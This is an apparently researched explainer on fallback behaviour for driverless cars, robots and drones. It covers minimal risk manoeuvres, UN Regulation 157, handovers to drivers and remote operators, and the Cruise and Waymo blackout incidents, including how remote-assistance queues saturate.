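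Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane boundaries preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles if the boundaries are correct and lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection. The second condition may not hold in their test system, because a single network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare could corrupt both outputs at once. If the network missed a car and also misplaced the lane boundary, the backup might ignore an obstacle straight ahead.

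### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

There is no simple equation for when a tower of blocks will fall, so a robot can instead learn a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change it. A *latent safety filter* performs reachability analysis on these predictions. A classifier trained on labelled failures provides the margin ℓ, and reinforcement learning approximates V because a grid over latent states would be far too large.

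A world model can make absurd predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that the training data never covered, and the model predicts that the car will jump out to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

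Their solution is to count unfamiliar predictions as failures. An ensemble of five or ten additional networks predicts the next latent state, and a measure of their disagreement, u, separates lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness. If z is the latent state, the new margin is

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold set by conformal prediction. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. Reachability analysis then finds states from which the robot can no longer avoid either outcome, so the filter can act before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation.

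Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, on a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, and on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They compared it with a latent filter that considers only known failures.

| Task and measure | No filter | Known failures only | Known failures and unfamiliar predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 181 difficult starts: stayed safe | – | 63% | 82% |
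| Block pulling, 1,000 starts: failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Block pulling: succeeded | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Block pulling: actions replaced by the filter | 0% | 7% | 38% |
| Jenga, replays of 50 recorded failures: failed | 100% in the original recordings | 82% | 8% |

The new filter prevented more failures, but in the block task it replaced about five times as many actions and left 8 per cent of attempts unfinished, compared with 1 per cent. A variant with a cruder measure of disagreement had slightly fewer failures (18 per cent), but it replaced half of all actions, and only 54 per cent of attempts succeeded. The Jenga result is the most striking, though the replayed commands could not adapt to the filter as a person or a policy would.

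The new filter's advantage depends on how much information about failure the training data contain. In the car task, when trained on 1,000 safe drives and no random ones, it distinguished safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent, while the older filter did no better than guessing. After Seo and colleagues added 500 random drives, some of which ended in failure, both filters reached 97 per cent.

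If the networks' predictions for the backup action itself differ too much, the filter cannot handle the situation, so the robot halts and requests human help. The arm continued when the researchers changed the colour of the target block, but it halted when the images differed more drastically from the training data. The filter can still fail, because it assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and because the networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

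### Envelopes and detectors compared

| | Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Safety envelope |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must know | What normal inputs look like | How the system moves, what counts as failure, and which backup works |
| What it misses | Errors on familiar inputs, and familiar situations that have become dangerous | Hazards outside its model, such as unexpected ice, and obstacles that its sensors miss |
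| When it intervenes | Whenever the score crosses a threshold, even if nothing is at risk | Near the edge of the recoverable set, or earlier if its assumptions are cautious |

An envelope should cause fewer unnecessary interventions where engineers know the dynamics well. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

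Detectors have an advantage over envelopes when the fault is in the information the envelope relies on. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a worn sensor mounting that causes more vibration. A detector might flag the shaky images, while an envelope would keep calculating with the distances estimated from them.

The detector and the envelope work well together if the detector's alarm makes the envelope more cautious. If the road surface looks unfamiliar, for example, the car could assume that it can brake at only 2 m/s². At 20 m/s it would then drop back from 40 m to 95 m behind the car in front, or keep the 40 m gap if both cars slowed to about 12 m/s.

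## Choosing a fallback that is safe to end in

The usual fallback for a car is to brake to a standstill, but stopping in a motorway lane may not be safe, because other vehicles can hit the car for as long as it stands there. Simple envelope calculations leave out this risk by treating a stationary car as safe. Designers have to count the risk of staying in the final position as well as the risk of getting there.

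The term *minimal risk condition* (MRC) can make a fallback sound safer than it is. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that an MRC is only the least risky state available at the time. That state may still be unacceptably risky.

### Ranking the options

For each option, let m be the probability of a crash on the way to the final position, s the probability of a crash for each minute spent there, and T the number of minutes until the car drives off or somebody removes it. As long as these probabilities are small, the total risk is about

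R = m + sT.

Suppose a driverless car is in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway when the rain becomes heavier than its ODD allows, and help will take 30 minutes to arrive. The table gives illustrative risks in crashes per 100,000 alarms.

| Option | Getting there | Remaining for 30 minutes | Total, all sensors working | Total, rear sensors failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip slowly | 40 | 0 | 40 | 540 |
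| Leave at the next exit and park | 6 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 506.6 |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | 3 | 15 | 18 | 518 |
| Stop in lane | 5 | 300 | 305 | 305 |

With all its sensors working, the car should take the exit. The shoulder is easier to reach but a worse place to wait. If the rear sensors fail, the car cannot detect traffic approaching in the slow lane, so the last column adds 500 for crossing into that lane blind. Stopping in lane is the only option that avoids the crossing, so it goes from the worst option to the best. But if help takes more than about 50 minutes, the risk of standing in the lane exceeds the risk of the blind lane change.

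Even then, the stop in lane is 46 times as risky as the exit was when the sensors worked. In *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue that a system needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions (MRCs) to cope with different kinds of degradation. Kröger and Brettin describe this hierarchy as ordering MRCs by how restrictive they are. Whether an MRC is acceptable depends on how often the system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), how risky the final position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation.

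The risk from a fallback depends on how often the car uses it. In the example, about three in 1,000 stops in lane lead to a crash. If the car stopped in lane whenever it rained hard, say once in 1,000 hours, these stops would cause about three crashes per million hours. If it did so only when its rear sensors failed in heavy rain, say once in a million hours, they would cause about three per billion hours. A developer could reasonably accept stopping in lane for the rare sensor failure but not for heavy rain alone.

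Designers also have to decide which equipment must survive a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, point out that a car may need less working hardware to complete an MRM than to drive on. They combine two overlapping sensors' contributions to a capability, q₁ and q₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with the formula 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Contributions of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8. If the stronger sensor fails, 0.5 remains, about 63 per cent of the original capability. If restricted driving requires 70 per cent and an MRM requires 40 per cent, the car may then pull over but not finish its trip.

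A separate check covers each direction around the car, because a car that keeps most of its sensing may still be unable to detect what is behind it. The weakest part of the system also sets a limit, so good sensors cannot make up for failed steering. Ferreira and Fallahi tried the method only on an artificial vehicle design, and they describe the formula as an engineering rule that does not give probabilities.

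### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h while a driver remains available to take over. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

When such a system reaches its limits, it must issue a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over, and intensify it within 4 s. If the driver does not respond, the system must perform an MRM, starting at least 10 s after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin the MRM immediately.

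If the system can predict a limit, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. A car holding 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) covers 361 m in 10 s. Braking at 4 m/s², which is normally the upper limit in an MRM, takes another 163 m. The system must therefore issue the request at least 524 m before the motorway ends. For an event it could not predict, such as a load falling from a lorry, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the event.

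The regulation leaves the ranking of stopping places to the manufacturer. The car must stop where it achieves "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", which include traffic, weather and system failures. The possible places range from an emergency lane to the car's own lane. The regulation requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk but gives no figure for how much risk may remain after the stop. (The phrase "mitigated risk condition", which a draft amendment to another UN regulation proposes, promises less and is probably more accurate.)

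A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an MRM, and the regulation lets such a lane change disturb other traffic more than an ordinary one. If the target lane looks empty, the system must assume that a vehicle is approaching at the limit of its rear sensors' range. On a road with a speed limit of 130 km/h, it must assume that this vehicle is doing 160 km/h. Let v be the car's own speed and Δv the difference between the two speeds. If the other vehicle starts to brake after B seconds, at a rate A, and must stay at least C seconds' travel behind, the rear sensors need a range of

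D = BΔv + Δv²/(2A) + Cv.

In an ordinary lane change, A = 3 m/s², B = 0.4 s and C = 1 s. In an MRM lane change towards a slower lane, A = 3.7 m/s² and C = 0.5 s, and B can be zero if the car has signalled for 3 s and drifted towards the line for 1 s. A car that has slowed to 80 km/h needs a range of 113 m for the ordinary lane change and 78 m for the MRM. If its rear sensors have deteriorated to a range of 100 m, it may therefore still change lanes to stop, but not to overtake.

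### When the fallback causes harm

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). In its November recall report, Cruise said the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and had therefore tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was.

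Pulling over is usually a better fallback than stopping in traffic. But if a person is under the car, stopping is better, because almost any movement will injure them further. The software can't account for this unless it has identified what the car hit. After a collision it cannot interpret, a system should probably stay still, even in a traffic lane, until a person has checked around and under the car.

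Staying still can cause harm too, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve the cars manually. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

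Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car will sometimes ask remote staff for a "confirmation check". According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during the power failure. But the cars that asked for confirmation did so at about the same time, and Waymo later told city officials that the surge had delayed its replies. The waiting time T, which may be short when one car needs help, grew for many cars at once.

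Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Operational and software failures are hard to separate here, because stopping to ask is a good fallback only if the answer comes soon. The formula for a single car also omits the harm to the patient in the delayed ambulance. Developers who rank stopping places by crash risk alone will underestimate the harm of blocking a road. They also need a separate estimate for events that stop much of a fleet.

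In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of interference with the emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to signs of danger such as flares and smoke. The regulator called this a functional insufficiency and said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. Regulation 157 also lists approaching emergency vehicles among the unplanned but very likely events that may require a transition demand, but a car without a driver has to deal with them itself.

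Stopping keeps a car from driving into an emergency scene, but the stationary car may then block the next fire engine. Regulation 157 allows a car to leave its lane to form a corridor for emergency vehicles where national rules or common practice require it, and a driverless car needs a comparable way to clear the road. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites an investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of Waymo cars. One of these workers was a police officer responding to a mass shooting.

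NHTSA did not name a company in its letter. It said it would meet with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and it warned of enforcement without specifying penalties. Axios considered Waymo the obvious target and reported that the company declined to comment (*Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026). NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue by mid-July.

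Waymo had responded more fully in March, at a city hearing on the power cut, where it apologised and described changes to its driving software, more training for its emergency hotline staff, and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders cannot estimate T. The software update for its June recall also improved the response to emergency vehicles, though the recall report published by NHTSA mentions this only for cars that detect a possible construction zone. The newsletter *Mid-Summer News* notes that Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, recalled its software for driving into heavy smoke at a fire scene.

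### Leaving a minimal risk condition

The rules give much less detail on how a car should start moving again. Under Regulation 157, the system switches off after an MRM, and the car must stay stopped until somebody operates it manually. The 2023 text also requires a new engine start before the driver can reactivate the system, although GlobalAutoRegs lists a later, adopted supplement that changes the wording on engine starts. These provisions are written for cars with somebody in the driver's seat.

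Kröger and Brettin report that before a fully automated vehicle resumes after a stop, the European Union requires confirmation that the cause has gone, from the system's self-checks, an operator or both. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. In Germany, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and may suggest another. In Switzerland, if the system cannot drive away by itself, only a driver on the spot may move the car. None of these rules specifies in detail what to do when the cause persists.

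Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 causes of a minimal risk maneuver and worked through five of them with up to eight knowledgeable participants, asking at each step what the car and its remote operator could still do. The exercise shows how much the right response depends on the cause, though it doesn't estimate how often each outcome occurs. A car that stopped for rain may be able to continue once the rain eases. Waiting doesn't help a car with a failed power supply, so somebody has to collect it or let it drive with reduced capability to a better place.

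Continuing to move with a fault also carries risks. Kröger and Brettin consider a faulty car that has stopped in a motorway lane but might still be able to reach the shoulder. On the way, it could lose its connection to the operator or swerve because of the fault, and drivers who had begun to treat it as a fixed obstacle might not expect it to move.

Even a car with no faults may be safer staying on the shoulder than rejoining traffic. If it accelerates from a standstill at 2 m/s², it takes 15 s and 225 m to reach 30 m/s, while traffic already moving at 30 m/s covers 450 m. Unless it can build up speed on the shoulder first, the car therefore needs a gap of at least 225 m to the nearest vehicle behind it, plus a safe following distance. Rear sensors that were adequate for the lane change during the MRM may not be adequate for the return.

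Sometimes an operator's only options, staying and moving, both carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest dealing with this in advance by restricting the ODD to places where an MRM can end acceptably. A car that can drive well through a long tunnel might still have to avoid it if the tunnel has no shoulder and a breakdown would leave the car in the only lane.

### Why remote driving needs an automatic fallback

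Some companies want a remote operator to drive the car through places that its automated system cannot handle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a construction site. The automated system reaches the edge of its ODD and calls a remote operator, who starts guiding the car past the workers, but the connection fails halfway through. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system is now outside its ODD, so it may be unable to carry out a proper MRM.

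In simulations of an urban road, researchers judged it unsafe, under their assumptions, for a car to brake in a straight line whenever it loses the connection. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. Brettin and colleagues, who include several of those researchers, later argued that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), even if it ends well.

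Operators currently choose where to allow remote driving mainly by the quality of the mobile network, but hardly anyone can guarantee a connection reliable enough for safety. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system in the vehicle can complete an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) without the remote operator. The safety argument then depends on that system instead of an uninterrupted connection. If the system cannot recognise construction workers, for example, remote driving through a construction site remains unsafe however good the network is.

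The proposal makes remote driving less useful as a way around the limits of automation. The car must perceive the construction site well enough to stop there safely, even if it cannot drive through alone. Stopping safely is easier than driving through, but it probably requires some of the same abilities.

### Robots that need somewhere to go

A drone that cuts its motors falls, and one that hovers will eventually run out of battery. A legged robot that freezes in mid-step may topple over, and one that stops at the foot of a ladder may endanger the person on the ladder. The fallback for such robots needs to take them somewhere they can safely stop, and the right place depends on what is nearby.

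AESOP (2024) uses a language model to decide whether an unusual situation calls for a fallback and which one, but people have to define the possible destinations beforehand. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced FORTRESS, which looks for destinations while the robot is working normally. Large models are too slow to query in an emergency, so FORTRESS queries them in advance and stores the results.

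During normal flight, a drone's vision-language model receives a camera image and an instruction such as to point to empty, flat roofs. FORTRESS combines the points it returns with depth measurements to obtain positions in space. Another model lists ways in which things could go wrong nearby, such as "near human" or "high temperature". An *embedding model*, which converts text into a list of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, then measures the distance d between each hazard and a description of what surrounds a given place. FORTRESS treats the place as unsafe if

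d < Δ,

where Δ is a threshold for that hazard. Conformal prediction sets it from descriptions of safe scenes, so that only about 5 per cent of them, for example, cause a false alarm. These false alarms can add up. With ten hazards that each wrongly exclude a different 5 per cent of safe places, the robot would lose half of them.

When a separate monitor raises an alarm, a planner takes one of the stored destinations and searches for a path to it that avoids obstacles and unsafe places. If it finds none, it tries the next destination.

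Ganai and colleagues tested the hazard check on artificial descriptions of scenes around boats and cars, and on data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. They compared it with asking models directly whether each scene was safe. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Scenes | FORTRESS, with three embedding models | Best model asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 72%, 81%, 97% | 83% |
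| Car | 78%, 89%, 90% | 86% |
| ANYmal | 66%, 73%, 90% | 87% |

FORTRESS was more accurate than direct questioning on every set of scenes when it used the best embedding model for that set. But a different embedding model was best for each set, and two of the three did much worse than direct questioning on the real robot's data. A developer who could not test the embedding models on the relevant scenes might easily choose a poor one. The models questioned directly, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also old, and current ones would probably do better.

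The advantage in speed is clearer. The hazard check took 0.011 s on the drone's computer, while asking the models directly took between 0.5 and 3.2 s on average. Planning a path took another 1.28 s on average, so a drone flying at 10 m/s would travel about 13 m during planning. Finding destinations took nearly 6 s and listing hazards up to 16 s, which is tolerable only because the drone does both before the alarm.

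In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans to land on a roof in more than 90 per cent of cases. For comparison, Ganai and colleagues adapted AESOP by giving it the same method of finding roofs. The adapted AESOP avoided only collisions, so some of its plans led close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. Another adapted method kept 4 m away from every object, dangerous or not, and often found no path.

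A real drone then chose among five model buildings. One was on fire, one was under construction, one had cars on its roof, and two had safe roofs. The drone landed on a roof garden. This demonstration shows that the parts can work together on a real drone, but a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, and a single landing is weak evidence of reliability. The experiment with the ANYmal robot tested only whether FORTRESS recognised hazards, and the robot did not have to carry out a fallback. FORTRESS correctly treated a person and a ladder as safe separately and a person on a ladder as dangerous.

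FORTRESS still relies on people to specify the general kinds of destination, such as empty roofs, and it keeps a fixed distance from each hazard regardless of the wind or the ground. In the simulated cases where it found no safe plan, every roof had a hazard on it. The drone would then need another kind of destination or a last resort such as a parachute.

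## Handing control to a person

When a vehicle cannot continue alone, it can hand control to a person in the driver's seat or to a remote driver. It can also keep control and ask a remote assistant to confirm or advise. How well this works depends largely on how much time the person has and what they can see.

| Who receives the handover | Time available | What the person can see | If nobody answers |
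|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the seat | Usually at least 10 s on a motorway, under UN Regulation 157 | The road, mirrors and instruments, after looking up | The car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| Remote driver | Fractions of a second for each correction while the vehicle moves | Delayed video, without the feel of the vehicle | The vehicle needs a safe manoeuvre of its own |
| Remote assistant | As long as the vehicle can safely wait | Camera images and the vehicle's question | The vehicle pulls over, or waits where it is |

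Remote driving is difficult because the connection delays both the video and the driver's response. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 30 m/s (67 mph) covers 9 m in that time. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, at which speed it covers 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds.

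Remote assistance can tolerate longer delays because the vehicle keeps control. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars. They answer requests as they arrive rather than watching the cars continuously. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the problem itself before the answer arrives. None of the seven companies Markey asked would disclose how often its assistants help.

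The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles can reject dangerous advice. But a vehicle often requests help because it cannot assess the situation, so it may have no good grounds for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without touching the controls.

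The vehicle still needs a plan for when no answer comes. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless lorries, says its vehicle would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over, but this does not settle what a car should do if the connection works and every assistant is busy.

### How long a driver needs

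Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 s. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 s to almost 20 s. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device or looking at another task.

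An average also hides the slowest drivers, who matter most when designers decide how much notice to give. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive a motorway simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was 4.6 s without a secondary task and 6.1 s when they had been reading, while the slowest responses took 25.7 s and 21.0 s respectively. A limit of 10 s would therefore be long enough for the typical driver in either condition, but not for everyone.

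A driver can take the wheel before understanding the traffic. In simulator research for German insurers, Vogelpohl, Vollrath and colleagues (2016) found that 90 per cent of heavily distracted drivers had their hands on the wheel within 6 to 7 s and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8 s. However, it took 12 to 15 s for the same share to check the mirror and speedometer.

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) tested the effect of distraction in *Is Take-over Time All That Matters?* Their 79 participants wrote an email, read news or watched a video before taking control of a simulated car. These tasks had little effect on how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel, but distracted drivers then controlled the car less well.

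Drivers take even longer to steer steadily. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off the automation either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road. Drivers needed about 35 to 40 s to stabilise their position in the lane. At 130 km/h, a car covers 1.4 km in 40 s, so the 524 m of notice that Regulation 157 requires at that speed before the end of a motorway is enough for the car to stop but not for the driver's steering to settle. Unsettled steering is a greater concern if the car has handed over because of roadworks or heavy rain than on an empty, straight road, where it is not necessarily dangerous.

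### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such handovers are difficult. In industrial plants and aircraft, designers had automated the tasks they understood and left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed. But people lose skills they do not use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may no longer be good at manual control. A failure also tends to call for unusual actions, which require more skill than normal operation.

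Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can get their attention back, but they then need time to work out what the process has been doing. She also argued that the most reliable automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

One reply to Bainbridge is to monitor the driver. Regulation 157 requires the system to treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 s. This can reveal that a driver has fallen asleep, but not whether an alert driver knows about the lorry in the next lane, so it is only a partial answer.

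Warning the driver earlier helps. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either 5 s or 7 s of notice before they reached an obstacle. Those with less time acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. However, a car can warn the driver only as early as its sensors and maps allow.

The remaining option is to have people practise taking control. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator where that is impractical. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had already done one takeover in an experiment responded faster to the next. But practice has to cover more than steering. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact,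 but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Airlines can train pilots on these tasks regularly, but most car owners have no comparable training.

Remote assistants avoid part of the problem Bainbridge described. They handle requests throughout a shift, so they don't have to stay alert through long uneventful periods. But ordinary requests give them little practice with a citywide emergency, and each assistant serves many cars.

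### The San Francisco blackout

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, by the company's count, but some stopped to ask a remote assistant for confirmation. In a January filing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, that a car that has asked for confirmation waits until somebody answers.

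The filing and the city's own records, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins returning some cars to its depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
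| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | The city sends firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and tells driverless car companies to avoid the area |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking Grant Avenue, and one is still on hold at 17:53 |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
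| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the CPUC's definition of needing outside help, so SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars probably counts stops rather than cars. Waymo says ordinary congestion or other drivers caused some of these stops. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the cars in the rest.

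The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true numbers were higher, because its staff prioritized running the service over recording incidents.

Emergency services also had to wait. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Clearing a blocked street therefore depended on a second overloaded group of people. Waymo had an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

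Waymo attributes the delays to the spike in requests. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company initially refused to disclose the number of stopped cars, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later Waymo released the number of stops, but not how many cars had stalled, how many requests they had made or how long they had waited for answers.

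Other causes may have contributed to the delays. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* said that the power cut's effect on local connectivity had also delayed confirmations. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Some of the cars were also blocking one another, so answering a car's question first would not have helped if the car ahead still couldn't move.

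Smith also argues that a car classed as Level 4 may be better labelled Level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

### Why a queue can fail suddenly

A fleet can run out of help even when its staffing looks generous. Suppose 1,000 cars each make one request an hour, and each request takes an operator one minute. That is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 17 operators busy on average. If the requests are independent, more than 30 will be open at once only about 0.1 per cent of the time, so 30 operators would seem to be plenty.

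Now suppose that a power cut makes the cars ask ten times as often. They would send 10,000 requests an hour, but 30 operators can clear only 1,800. The backlog does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting does not ask again. Each car drives for an average of 6 minutes between requests and then stands still for W minutes, including the minute an operator spends on its question. Once all 30 operators are busy, the cars send requests only as fast as the operators answer them:

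1,000/(6 + W) = 30 per minute, so W ≈ 27 minutes.

If each of the 1,000 cars asks for help ten times as often as normal, 30 operators can't keep up, and about 820 cars are standing still at any moment. Answering every request immediately would keep about 143 operators busy. Thirty operators already fall behind when each car asks about twice as often as normal.

The calculation of 0.1 per cent failed because it assumed independent requests. Exits from the validated domain are often correlated, since one power cut or storm can affect every car in a district. A company that staffs for average demand will therefore have too few operators when many cars need help at once. Approval requests from language model agents could pile up in the same way. Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025) adds that a company can rent more computing power at short notice but cannot add trained operators as quickly.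 It also notes that Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks to make its cars safer.

Koopman, who blamed operational management for the episode, said in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo says it suspended service almost an hour after requests surged. The example supports acting early, because at the higher rate 30 operators could keep up with only about 210 cars, so the company would have to take nearly four-fifths of the fleet off the road. Suspending service does not by itself help a car already waiting at a junction, which may be why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

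Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, described the scale of the power cut as a unique challenge and said that the company's confirmation checks had worked in smaller ones. That defence is weak. A queue can go from almost empty to overwhelmed when demand doubles, so success in a small power cut is little evidence that the checks will work in a large one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, rejected the idea that the event was unusual. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

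Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its own ride-hailing cars completed every trip that day. But each of those cars had a human driver using driver assistance, so none had to queue for an operator.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a region as having a power cut. A Waymo manager said that cars given this information do not need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

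Reducing requests is probably more effective than hiring more operators. In the example, if the update prevented 90 per cent of the requests, 17 busy operators would again be enough. But the cars would cross dark signals without a check that Waymo had considered worthwhile, so the company needs evidence that they can cross safely without it. The update is also specific to power cuts. After an earthquake, cars could request help with rubble, closed bridges and people directing traffic, all at the same time.

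Koopman wants regulators to require proof that a company could handle an earthquake, and Cummings wants them to require backup remote operations. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that both favour extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. San Francisco has similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test with public agencies. Regulators would need staffing figures to judge such plans. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, as SFCTA reports, although it had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

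No regulator appears to have published a finding on who or what was at fault in the blackout. In May, the CPUC's staff asked Waymo for more information about its procedures during major disruptions, and in August they approved a larger service area. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on public roads.

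In April, the California DMV had adopted new rules that require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). These limits address the hotline delays and the blocked fire engines. The announcement also mentions standards for remote staff, but no time limit for them to answer a car.

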